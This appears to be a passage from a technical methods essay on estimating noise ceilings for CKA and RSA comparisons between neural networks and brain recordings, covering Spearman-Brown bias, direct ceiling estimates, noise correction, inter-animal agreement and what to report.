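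To compare the formula with the true repeat CKA, write a for ‖S‖², e for ‖N‖², and b for the inner product of S and N, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For covariance matrices, b is never negative. Expanding the squares gives

‖S + N‖² = a + 2b + e

‖S + 2N‖² = a + 4b + 4e

Half-to-half CKA is therefore a/(a + 4b + 4e). Putting this into 2r/(1 + r) gives

Spearman-Brown estimate = a / (a + 2b + 2e)

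true repeat CKA = a / (a + 2b + e)

Any noise makes the estimate too low. If the data are very noisy, the estimate can be as low as half the true repeat CKA, which would make the ceiling too low by a factor of up to √2.

The error arises because CKA compares dot products. If each response is signal plus noise, the dot product of the responses to two stimuli contains both signal-times-noise and noise-times-noise terms. Doubling the number of repeats halves the variance of the signal-times-noise terms but quarters the variance of the noise-times-noise terms, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all of the error variance halves.

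Xiong and colleagues give a closely related expansion for their squared distance. When noise is correlated across units, the bias in their estimate from trial averages has one term inversely proportional to the number of repeats and another inversely proportional to its square.

The simulated neuron from earlier sections provides a check. It has a signal variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25 in the average of four repeats. For one unit, CKA is the squared correlation, so the neuron's split-half correlation of 0.5 means a half-to-half CKA of 0.25. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.40, but the true repeat CKA is (0.5/0.75)², or 0.44. The ceiling is 0.67, which matches the two thirds of the variance that a perfect model explained.

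Applying the Spearman-Brown formula before squaring would have given the correct ceiling here, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which the formula turns into 0.67. But this shortcut is exact only if N is a multiple of S, which means that the noise has the same pattern of covariances as the signal. This is always true for one unit but unlikely for a population.

In a two-unit example, one unit has a signal variance of 1 and no noise, and the other has no signal and a noise variance of 0.87 in the full average. The noise is orthogonal to the signal, so b is 0. Half-to-half CKA is again 0.25, but repeat CKA is 0.57 and the ceiling is 0.76. The noise contributes only through e, so doubling the number of repeats raises CKA more than it does with a single unit.

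Half-to-half CKA alone therefore can't determine the ceiling. If it equals h, the ceiling can be anywhere from 2√h/(1 + √h), when the noise has the same pattern as the signal, to 2√h/√(1 + 3h), when the noise is orthogonal to the signal. The table compares this range with the square root of the Spearman-Brown estimate.

| Half-to-half CKA | Ceiling from Spearman-Brown | True ceiling, noise like the signal | True ceiling, noise orthogonal to the signal |
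|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The error hardly matters for clean recordings, but for noisy ones the estimated ceiling is too low, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are.

### Estimating the ceiling directly

Split repeats still contain everything needed for the ceiling. Let X₁ and X₂ be the averages over two separate groups of repeats, and let X be the average over all of them. With many stimuli, X₁′X₂ is proportional to S and X′X is proportional to S + N, so

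ceiling ≈ ‖X₁′X₂‖ / ‖X′X‖

For the simulated neuron, the covariance between the halves is 0.5 and the variance of the full average is 0.75, which gives 0.67. For the pair of units with orthogonal noise, the same calculation gives 0.76. No Spearman-Brown correction is necessary, because the numerator estimates the signal covariance regardless of how many repeats are in each group. The groups can differ in size, so the number of repeats can be odd.

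With few stimuli, however, this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 50 units have only independent noise and the researcher shows 100 stimuli. The true ceiling is 0, but the formula gives about 1.15. The entries of X₁′X₂ are chance covariances, and squaring them makes them add up instead of cancelling. Even with 10,000 stimuli, the estimate would be about 0.14.

The correction for few stimuli solves most of this problem. Write HSICₛ(X₁, X₂) for Song and colleagues' estimator applied to the kernel matrices of the two averages. The procedure is then:

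1. Divide the repeats at random into two groups and average the responses within each group.
2. Compute HSICₛ(X₁, X₂).
3. Do this for many random divisions and average the results. If the average is negative, set it to zero.
4. Divide by HSICₛ(X, X), computed from the average over all repeats, and take the square root.

For unrelated halves, the result of step 2 scatters around zero. The final ceiling is still biased because it involves a ratio and a square root. It also shares the weaknesses of the single-unit ceiling. Setting negative averages to zero raises it, as does noise that recurs across repeats, while a signal that changes between repeats lowers it.

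This ceiling applies to stimulus-corrected CKA. Naive CKA needs a different ceiling, because having few stimuli raises naive scores for perfect and imperfect models alike. Unit-corrected CKA needs a third, because noise that is independent across units does not lower it on average. If all the noise is independent, its ceiling is 1, however noisy each unit is.

This matters for an analysis by Chun and colleagues, who computed CKA between every pair of repeats within V1, V4 and IT for the 100 images that the macaques saw repeatedly. Unit-corrected CKA was much higher in V1 and V4 than in IT, and they concluded that IT responses vary more from repeat to repeat. That conclusion seems broader than the algebra supports, because independent noise drops out of this score. The low value in IT suggests that the noise electrodes share within a repeat is large relative to the signal they share, but it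 does not show how much a single electrode's response varies.

### Comparing single repeats with the average

If the researcher tests a model on single repeats, the correct ceiling is ‖S‖/‖S + N₁‖, where N₁ is the noise covariance of one repeat. Correlating each repeat with an average over repeats, as in the mouse study, comes close to this, but the exact result depends on whether the average includes the repeat in question:

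- **Repeat left out.** The CKA is the correct ceiling multiplied by the ceiling for an average of n − 1 repeats, so it is slightly too low.
- **Repeat included.** The CKA is ‖S + N₁/n‖/‖S + N₁‖, which is slightly too high because the same noise appears on both sides.

Meszéna and colleagues do not say which version they used. With 40 repeats and a ceiling of 0.77, the two versions would differ by only about 0.01 if there were many stimuli.

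The small number of stimuli is a bigger concern. The earlier formula for shuffled data gives an average naive CKA of 0.33 for seven gratings and an effective dimensionality of 2 on each side. If the study used naive CKA, both the scores and the ceilings are probably too high. Meszéna and colleagues caution that, with so few stimuli, CKA is less specific than their main analysis, which compares response profiles across preferred orientations.

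Their ceilings also apply only to single repeats. The adapted network scored 0.86 on trial averages, above the ceiling of 0.77, which is possible because averaging removes most of the noise. If 0.77 were accurate for single repeats, the ceiling for an average of 40 independent repeats would be at least 0.99.

### When Spearman-Brown does work: splitting the units

The Spearman-Brown formula is correct for splitting units, which has a different mathematical structure. The earlier formula for few units gives an average stimulus-corrected CKA of about p/(p + g − 1) for two separate samples of p units from a population with effective dimensionality g. Doubling the number of units changes this to 2p/(2p + g − 1), which is exactly the Spearman-Brown result. With g = 100, for example, the score rises from 0.34 for 50 units to 0.50 for 100 units.

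This is because a kernel matrix is a sum over units. Each unit adds its own table of similarities, much as each question on a test adds to a person's total. The variance of the sampling error in the average table is therefore inversely proportional to the number of units. Repeats enter the calculation before the responses are multiplied together, so their noise behaves differently.

Splitting units instead of repeats also changes the definition of a perfect model, from one that reproduces the signals of the recorded units to one that arranges the stimuli as the whole population does. Even without noise, the CKA between this second model and the recorded units can be below 1, because those units are an incomplete sample of the population. A network layer is usually a model of the whole population rather than of the particular neurons that were recorded.

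The table gives an example with 100 recorded units and a population of effective dimensionality 100. In the cases with noise, the noise is independent across units, and each unit's trial average has equal noise and signal variance.

| What the perfect model reproduces | Noise in the recording | Ceiling for stimulus-corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The signals of the recorded units | yes | 0.63 |
| The arrangement in the whole population | no | 0.71 |
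| The arrangement in the whole population | yes | 0.45 |

The last value is the product of the other two. A researcher who used only split repeats would set the ceiling for a network layer at 0.63, although a perfect model of the population could reach only 0.45. Splitting the units into two groups of 50 gives a CKA of 0.11 between the groups. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.20, whose square root is 0.45. Splitting the units therefore accounts for both the incomplete sample and the independent noise.

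Splitting the units fails when units recorded at the same time share noise, because the shared noise counts as agreement between the halves. If every pair of units in the example had a noise covariance of 0.05, unrelated to the signal covariances, splitting the units would give a ceiling of 0.49 instead of the correct 0.44.

A combined split avoids this. The researcher can estimate the population's signal HSIC with the two-repeat method of Xiong and colleagues, which compares only different units on different repeats. The researcher then divides this estimate by HSICₛ(X, X) for the full average, with each kernel matrix divided by its number of units, and takes the square root. The resulting ceiling accounts for the small number of units, independent noise and shared noise.

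These results affect how to read the ceilings of 0.52 in V1 and 0.79 in IT from *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*. Each ceiling predicts how well two equally large samples of neurons would agree. A perfect model with no noise and no missing units could reach about the square root of the ceiling, which is 0.72 in V1 and 0.89 in IT. These values are approximate because the study used correlation distances and rank correlations, which are not simple sums over units. The IT neurons also came from electrode arrays, so neurons recorded at the same time may have shared noise.

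### Correcting the score for noise

Instead of reporting a ceiling, a researcher can estimate what the score would have been without noise. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. For two noisy systems X and Y, it divides the CKA between their full averages by both ceilings:

noise-corrected CKA = CKA(X, Y) / (ceiling of X × ceiling of Y)

If there are many stimuli and the noise in the two systems is independent, the noise terms cancel exactly. A noise-free network has a ceiling of 1, so only the brain's ceiling affects the correction. For example, a CKA of 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.67 gives a corrected score of 0.60.

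The numerator and denominator must refer to the same amount of data, but in the formula that Feather and colleagues give for RSA, they don't. The numerator compares averages over half the repeats, while the Spearman-Brown correction converts the reliabilities in the denominator to those of the full data. Suppose two animals have identical signals and equally noisy responses, so that the similarity between half-averages is 0.5 both within and between animals. The noise-free score is 1, but the formula gives 0.5/0.67, or 0.75. Without the Spearman-Brown correction, it gives 0.5/0.5, or 1, which is correct.

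The same mismatch would be worse for CKA. If two identical systems had a half-to-half CKA of 0.25, both within each system and between them, dividing 0.25 by the Spearman-Brown value of 0.40 would give 0.63. Using the full averages in the numerator does not fix this, because the Spearman-Brown estimate is too low. The corrected score would then be between 0.44/0.40 and 0.57/0.40, or 1.11 to 1.43.

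Two approaches do work for CKA. One uses half-averages throughout:

noise-corrected CKA = CKA(X₁, Y₂) / √( CKA(X₁, X₂) × CKA(Y₁, Y₂) )

Feather and colleagues justify their correction with an approximation that holds when correlations are close to 1. Linear CKA does not need this approximation, because the formula above is exact under the assumptions of the derivation. However, the formula wastes data because its numerator uses only half of each system's repeats. Averaging over both ways of pairing the halves and over many splits recovers some of the loss.

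The other approach uses the direct ceiling. Dividing a noise-free model's CKA with the full average by ‖X₁′X₂‖/‖X′X‖ cancels the term ‖X′X‖ and leaves

noise-corrected CKA = ‖X′Y‖² / (‖X₁′X₂‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

This differs from ordinary CKA only in the denominator, where the brain's similarity to itself is computed between separate repeats. The numerator still uses all the data. Xiong and colleagues' two-repeat correction uses the same idea. It also leaves out each unit's comparison with itself, which corrects for having few units. For more than two repeats, they suggest averaging over all pairs of different repeats.

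If two brain areas are recorded in the same animal and session, their noise may be correlated. A change in arousal, for example, can affect V1 and V4 together and make them look more similar than they are. To avoid this, the comparison between areas also has to use different repeats for each area.

Qian and colleagues used a matched correction to compare macaques and networks, but split units instead of repeats. They computed the classifier's preference for each image separately from two halves of each system's units. They then divided the geometric mean of the four correlations between systems by the geometric mean of the two correlations within systems. Each correlation used half of the units, so no Spearman-Brown correction was needed. Noise shared across a monkey's units would raise the correlations within each monkey but not those between monkeys, making the corrected score too low.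 The responses were averages over 50 repeats, which should keep this error small.

A corrected score makes it easier to compare recordings with different amounts of noise, but it doesn't show how large the correction was, so it is better to report the raw score and the ceiling as well. If the ceiling is 0.2, an error of 0.05 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.25 after the division, and any error in the ceiling adds to it. Corrected scores can also exceed 1 by chance. Setting those scores to 1 would bias an average over many comparisons downward, so it is better to keep them as they are.

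## Reading a score against its ceiling

Suppose a network layer has a CKA of 0.45 with recordings from a monkey's V4. Comparing split halves of the repeated trials gives a ceiling of 0.90, while recordings from a second monkey's V4 have a CKA of 0.50 with the first monkey's. The layer therefore reaches 50% of the split-half ceiling and 90% of the between-monkey ceiling. Researchers call both numbers noise ceilings, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a percentage.

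### Repeats and other animals

The ceiling from repeats limits every noise-free model, because no model can predict noise. Agreement between animals shows how alike two brains are on the chosen measure, and a model can exceed it.

Feather and colleagues nevertheless argue for comparing models with the agreement between animals. They observe that papers often leave this agreement to the supplement and present the gap to the ceiling from repeats as progress still to be made. If monkeys differ from one another, however, a model could close that gap only by copying the quirks of one monkey. Their proposed standard, the NeuroAI Turing Test, also covers behavior, but its test of internal responses works as follows:

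1. Choose a similarity measure and compute it for every pair of animals, with a correction for noise.
2. Compute it between the model and each animal, again with a correction for noise.
3. Compare the two sets of values. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference and the model is not systematically farther from the animals than they are from each other.

By this standard, some benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals for macaque IT, mouse visual cortex and human fMRI responses to natural images. A clear gap remains for macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex and human auditory cortex. Most of these figures come from fitted predictions of neural responses, so they do not apply to CKA.

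One objection is that the standard is too lenient. Recording few neurons, or placing electrodes at different spots in each animal, lowers the agreement between animals, which makes that agreement easier for a model to match. Feather and colleagues attribute this problem to the datasets and recommend checking how the agreement grows with more data. In mouse visual cortex, extrapolation suggests that agreement between mice approaches 1 as the number of recorded neurons increases, so much of the apparent difference between them came from sampling.

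The statistical test is also lenient when there are few animals. Two monkeys give one CKA value between animals and two between the model and the animals. A rank test on three values can't produce a p-value below 1/3, so no model could fail that part of the standard.

Others worry that researchers will optimize whatever measure becomes the target. Feather and colleagues answer that scores have plateaued or even fallen as models changed, which suggests they are not easy to game. They add that researchers should use several measures. Their answer is less reassuring for CKA, because researchers can train a network to optimize it directly.

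A model can also score higher than the second animal by resembling an average brain. Because CKA is a cosine, we can calculate how much higher. If two animals have a CKA of c with each other, the sum of their kernel matrices, scaled to the same norm, has a CKA of √((1 + c)/2) with each animal, which is 0.81 for c = 0.3. If many animals all have a CKA of c with one another, the average of their kernel matrices has a CKA of about √c with a new animal, which is 0.55 for the same c. The second animal's score is therefore a poor estimate of what a perfect model of the species' common structure would score.

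*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) had to estimate its ceiling from the agreement between participants, because no participant saw the same stimulus twice. Such a ceiling can be low because the data are noisy or because people differ, and the study's data can't separate the two.

The measure also affects how alike two animals appear. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose finding the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses accurately from another's, then using the same mappings between models and animals, in both directions. They first tried this on copies of a network trained from different random weights. Linear regression between the copies worked well on each unit's summed input but only moderately on its output, because each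 unit applies a nonlinear function to its input. A mapping that undid this function, applied a linear fit and then reapplied the function predicted the outputs much better. CKA allows only rotations and overall scaling, so it may be low between two animals partly because it is too strict to allow for real differences between brains of the same kind.

### How close are two monkeys?

Chun and colleagues measured this agreement with unit-corrected CKA in the two macaques of the THINGS recordings. It was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. They then compared both monkeys with the layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S.

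The networks' raw scores were lower for IT than for V1, but the agreement between the monkeys fell by a similar factor. Relative to that agreement, the networks were about equally close to all three areas. A researcher who looked only at the raw scores might have tried to fix the networks' later layers, even though another monkey's IT was little better than the networks at matching IT.

This is a good reason to report the agreement between animals, but the conclusion that the networks are equally close to each area is less secure. It rests on one pair of monkeys, and noise affects the two comparisons differently because it is present in both monkeys' data but not in the network's responses.

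Suppose two monkeys have a true CKA of 0.6 with each other, a network has a true CKA of 0.4 with each monkey, and the repeat CKA within each monkey is 0.5. Noise multiplies the score between monkeys by 0.5 but the network's score only by √0.5. The observed values are 0.30 and 0.28, so the network seems 94% as close as the other monkey, although the true figure is 67%. If the repeat CKA were 0.9, the network would seem 70% as close.

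Unit-corrected CKA does not remove the noise that electrodes share, and the low repeat CKA in IT suggests that this noise is strongest there relative to the signal. Shared noise may therefore have made the networks look better than they are, most of all in IT. Correcting both sets of values for noise, as Feather and colleagues require, would address this if the correction suits CKA.

### Scores and ceilings that don't match

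Recording different numbers of units creates a similar asymmetry. Suppose the true CKA is 0.3 both between two monkeys and between a network and a monkey. The researcher records 50 electrodes per monkey from an area with an effective dimensionality of 100, but reads out every unit in the network. By the formula for few units, stimulus-corrected CKA falls to 0.10 between the monkeys and to 0.17 between the network and a monkey. The network then appears to reach 173% of the agreement between animals, even though the researcher used the same estimator for both comparisons.

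Using different estimators for the score and the ceiling can cause the opposite error. If a researcher compares the network's stimulus-corrected score of 0.17 with the unit-corrected agreement of 0.3, the network appears to reach only 58% of the ceiling.

Dividing a naive score by a corrected ceiling is worse, because it can make unrelated systems look similar. In the earlier example with 100 stimuli and 50 units per side, two unrelated populations had a naive CKA of 0.25, and two samples from the same population had a stimulus-corrected CKA of 0.34. The unrelated populations' score would then be about three quarters of the ceiling.

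When a ceiling has an upper and a lower bound, the analyst must also choose which one to divide by. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared models with brain responses to city scenes using RSA. The upper bound is usually computed by correlating each participant's table of dissimilarities with the group average, which includes that participant. If the data are pure noise, this bound approaches 1/√n for n participants (0.2 for 25 people) instead of 0. The study therefore divided by the lower bound, which leaves the participant out of the average.

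The best model reached 51% of that bound. As a check, the study also corrected the model's correlation with the group average by dividing it by the square root of the average's reliability, 0.73. Squaring the corrected correlation, about 0.46, gave 21% of the reliable variance. The same model reached 51%, 46% or 21%, depending on the calculation.

### Small ceilings and ratios above 1

A ceiling is an estimate with its own error, which affects the ratio of score to ceiling more when the ceiling is small. Suppose the uncertainty in the ceiling is ±0.08. A score of 0.60 with a ceiling of 0.80 gives a ratio of 75%, with a range from 68% to 83%. A score of 0.15 with a ceiling of 0.20 also gives 75%, but the range is from 54% to 125%.

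Averaging many such ratios does not fix the problem, because underestimating the ceiling raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true ceiling is 0.2 and two estimates are 0.1 and 0.3, a score of 0.1 gives ratios of 100% and 33%. Their average is 67%, while the correct value is 50%. Maier and colleagues describe the average of ratios as the usual way to summarize encoding models across units. The same bias appears when a researcher averages CKA ratios over animals or brain areas. Averaging the scores and the ceilings separately before dividing is more stable, but it gives noisy recordings less influence on the result.

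Ratios above 1 are common in noisy data. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* predicted individual people's fMRI maps for many tasks and used the square root of the reliability between sessions as the ceiling. The average correlation between predicted and measured maps was 0.71, and the average ceiling was 0.80. But the model exceeded the ceiling in 176 of 1,012 combinations of person and task. The five people with the least reliable data accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that chance had made their ceilings too low.

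An occasional ratio above 1 is normal. The ceiling is an expected score, so a perfect model should exceed even an exact ceiling about half of the time. Ratios that stay above 1 across many recordings suggest a mistake, such as omitting a square root, using mismatched estimators or applying the Spearman-Brown correction to half-to-half CKA.

Some studies first check whether the ceiling is above zero. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* did this for each brain region and corrected for the number of regions tested. The check is worthwhile, but only if the ceiling averages zero for pure noise. The upper bound in the study of city scenes would not meet this condition.

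### Choosing the reliable units

Researchers often discard unreliable units before comparing a brain area with a model. If they then estimate the ceiling from the same repeats, the estimate will be too high. Suppose 1,000 electrodes record only noise while 100 stimuli are shown. If the cutoff is a split-half correlation of 0.2, about 23 electrodes will exceed it by chance. Their correlations average about 0.24, and the single-unit method gives them a ceiling of about 0.6, though the true value is 0.

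The bias from replacing negative reliabilities with zero has the same cause. Selecting units by their split-half reliability also raises the direct ceiling for CKA, because each unit's covariance with itself across the two groups of repeats enters the numerator. Chance agreement between the halves raises the ceiling but not the model's score, so the model's share of the ceiling is too low. If the researcher instead keeps the units the model predicts best, the share is too high.

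The remedy is to choose the units with one set of stimuli and compute both the score and the ceiling with another. Even then, the result describes only the selected units. If the reliable units in an area respond to simpler features than the rest, a simple model could match them well without matching the area as a whole.

### Ceilings for fitted models

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared a range of vision models with IT in monkeys and in four people. Their best model combined the layers of AlexNet (an early convolutional network) with classifiers for object categories, using weights fitted to data. This model reached the noise ceiling for humans, and they concluded that it fully explained the human IT data.

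Six years later, *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* (Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2020) corrected this result. The original analysis had averaged the human data across participants before testing the models, but its ceilings described the variability between individual participants. An average over people contains less noise than one person's data, so the models' scores were not comparable with the ceilings. The ceilings also did not account for the fitting. With a new ceiling designed for fitted models, the best model fell below the lower bound, but not significantly. Storrs and colleagues say that the claim that the model "fully explains" the data was overstated, but that the original paper's other claims stand.

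Fitting a model's weights can move its score above or below an ordinary noise ceiling. A model fitted to one person can capture that person's peculiarities, which a ceiling based on other people excludes. *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* found that models with fitted weights could exceed classical noise ceilings and proposed a new way to compute the ceilings. But even the correct model falls short if there are too few data to estimate its weights. Avitan and Golan note that the network that generated their simulated data was not guaranteed to reach the ceiling after they refitted it.

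CKA needs no fitting, but researchers often add some. They may weight the layers, drop or rescale principal components, or train a network on neural data. Reporting only the best layer also inflates the score. A fair reference goes through the same procedure. If the researcher fits a network's layers to one monkey's responses and tests the result on new images, they should do the same with another monkey's responses in place of the layers, using the same number of adjustable weights, the same training images and the same test.

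### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design respond differently to an image if their training started from different random weights. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, treat this variation as a second source of noise. If r_brain is the reliability of the recording and r_model is the correlation between training runs, they put the highest correlation to expect at

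√(r_brain × r_model)

Tests of the formula used simulated brains and models whose true similarity was known. A related conference abstract, *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, describes a ceiling that combines the reliability of repeats, people and models.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, human ratings of how authentic images look had a reliability of 0.67, which gives a ceiling of 0.82. The networks' reliability across training runs ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and accounting for it lowers the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78. One of the best network designs correlated with the ratings at 0.63, which is 77% of the ceiling based on the ratings alone and 81% of the ceiling that also includes the network's reliability.

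The combined ceiling makes sense for a claim about a design or a training method, because it allows for chance differences between runs. It doesn't suit a claim about one particular trained network, whose responses contain no noise, because lowering the ceiling would hide real errors. In the study of authenticity ratings, averaging the predictions of 60 networks raised the correlation to 0.73. Some of this gain probably came from averaging out chance differences between runs, though the networks also belonged to six different designs.

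Averaging over runs requires no new theory for CKA. A researcher can scale each run's kernel matrix to the same norm, average the matrices, and compare the result with the brain's kernel matrix. If the runs have an average CKA of 0.8 with one another and 0.40 with the brain, the average of many runs has a CKA with the brain of about 0.40/√0.8, or 0.45. Reporting both 0.40 and 0.45 shows how much the design shares with the brain and how far a single network is likely to fall short of that.

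### Why models at the ceiling can still be wrong

When a model reaches the noise ceiling, Schütt and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to reject it statistically and that finding its faults would take more data. MRC CBU's *has anyone seen the toolbox* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge brain research unit about RSA software, gives the strongest reading, that such a model fully explains the data, that any remaining mismatch is noise, and that it is time to stop working on the model. The more modest reading is better because different models can reach the same ceiling.

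Avitan and Golan studied how people choose the odd one out of three images. They estimated the ceiling by predicting each person's choice from the majority choice of the other 29 people who judged the same images. These predictions were correct 67.8% of the time. When they applied a fitted linear map to each network's responses, several of the 20 networks came close to this ceiling and none was significantly better than all the others, even though the networks differed in design and in what they had learned to do.

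We can learn little from such a tie, because in Avitan and Golan's simulations the wrong network often fit best even with millions of choices. With only a few thousand, the network that had produced the data fit best less than 20% of the time. With ten more networks among the candidates, the success rate leveled off near 70%. Even the type of network that had produced the data, convolutional or transformer, was identified correctly only 70.3% of the time. A version of CLIP, trained to match images with captions, was especially likely to fit best when another network had produced the data.

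Less flexible fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but lowered their accuracy. Avitan and Golan studied choices rather than neural recordings, and they caution that the size of this trade-off may differ for neural data. CKA involves no fitting, but it had trouble separating families of networks even in Han and colleagues' noise-free simulation.

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that could separate models with similar scores. They used fMRI recordings of 10 people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos, and compared 47 image and video networks with many regions of visual cortex. With linear regression, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost every region, and quite different networks had nearly the same scores. With RSA, the networks did not reach the agreement between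 people, but several were again statistically tied in most regions.

Höfling and colleagues then asked whether a network that resembles V1 also relates to the rest of visual cortex as V1 does. They measured how similar one person's V1 was to each visual region in another person, which gave V1 a similarity profile, and did the same for the other regions. The profiles were very consistent across people and different for each region. A network layer that matches V1 should have a similar profile, but no network matched people's profiles as closely as people matched each other's. V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks with the highest overall scores, matched the profiles of most regions poorly. Requiring a good profile as well as a good score left far fewer candidates for most regions.

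The main version of this analysis used RSA. No network had matched the agreement between people on that measure, so the analysis does not show a model that reaches the RSA ceiling with the wrong profile. The regression results come closer to showing this. V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and higher visual areas about equally well, but a good model of V1 should predict the higher areas less well, because it should lack the complex features they add. A network can evidently predict a region very well without working as the region does.

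The authenticity study has a similar example from behavior. Two networks, VGG19 and EfficientNetB3, correlated with people's authenticity ratings at 0.56 and 0.50. But those ratings were closely related to people's ratings of image quality. After the study controlled for quality, VGG19's correlation fell to 0.03 and EfficientNetB3's to 0.20, so VGG19's higher score mostly reflected image quality.

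Normalizing a score can hide how little it constrains a model. Höfling and colleagues remark that a model can be poorly aligned with a brain in many ways but strongly aligned in only a few. For CKA, geometry gives an exact bound. If two models each have a CKA of s with the same brain area, their CKA with each other is at least 2s² − 1, when that number is positive. At s = 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. At about 0.71 or below, their CKA with each other can be zero, because each can match a different half of the area's patterns. A model at 90% of a ceiling of 0.3 has a raw score of 0.27, so many unrelated models could reach the same percentage.

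Thobani and colleagues argue that accurate prediction and the ability to tell mechanisms apart need not conflict. In their simulated population, the mapping that accounted for the units' nonlinear function was better than linear regression both at predicting other copies and at separating the network's layers. This suggests that a better mapping can reduce the trade-off that Avitan and Golan found. A match at the ceiling is still not conclusive, because there may be several candidate models that the data cannot separate.

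### What a shortfall shows

A score below a sound ceiling is more informative than a score at the ceiling. If a model scores 0.5 where a perfect model would score 0.9, and both numbers are precise, noise cannot explain the difference. Chen and Bonner conclude from their simulations that a score well below the ceiling revealed a real difference between model and brain, while a score at the ceiling could mean either that the two did not differ or that the data were too unreliable to show a difference. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, a more sensitive experiment is needed, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes.

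A model that scores below an underestimated ceiling also scores below the true ceiling, so the conclusion that it falls short still holds. An estimate that is too high, for example because some noise recurs across repeats, can make a model appear to fall short when it doesn't.

Even a real shortfall in CKA may reflect only a difference in the relative strengths of the patterns rather than missing information. If a second monkey falls equally far below the ceiling estimated from repeats, and both comparisons are free of noise and sampling bias, the model matches the first monkey no worse than the second monkey does.

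A model can score close to its ceiling on CKA and still match the weaker patterns poorly. Chen and Bonner compared networks with human fMRI data one component at a time. The similarity dropped quickly after the strongest components, although many of the weaker ones were still reliable in both the networks and the brains. CKA gives those weaker components little weight, so when a model is close to its ceiling, it helps to also compare them separately.

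### What to report with a normalized CKA

None of these problems is visible in a percentage alone. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* avoided the division and plotted the ceiling on the same graphs as the raw RSA scores, which lets readers judge the gap for themselves. A report that does give a normalized CKA should state:

- **The raw score and the ceiling**, for each animal and brain area, with the formula that combines them.
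- **The source of the ceiling**: repeats, groups of units or other individuals. If there are two bounds, the report should say which one is the divisor.
- **The version of CKA**, including the kernel, any standardizing of units and the corrections for few stimuli and few units. The score and the ceiling need the same version.
- **The amount of data**: the numbers of stimuli, units and repeats behind each value, whether the model faced single repeats or averages, and the effective dimensionality of the responses.
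- **Every choice made with the data**, such as which units to keep, which layer to report and which weights to fit, and whether the test used separate stimuli.
- **The number of training runs** and how much their scores varied.
- **The uncertainty of the ratio**, from recomputing the score and the ceiling together on subsets of the stimuli. Drawing stimuli with replacement is risky here, because two copies of one stimulus bring back the comparison of a stimulus with itself. If the signal may have changed between repeats, an interval from the raw score to the normalized one is also useful.
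- **A shuffled control**, and the agreement between animals if there is more than one.

With these details, a reader can redo the calculation for a different question. Suppose a paper reports a stimulus-corrected CKA of 0.40 between a network and 120 electrodes, with a ceiling of 0.90 from repeats, so the network reaches 44% of the ceiling. If the area has an effective dimensionality of 60, recording from only 120 electrodes would multiply the score of a perfect model of the whole area by 0.82. The ceiling for such a model is therefore 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.74, and the network reaches 54% of it.
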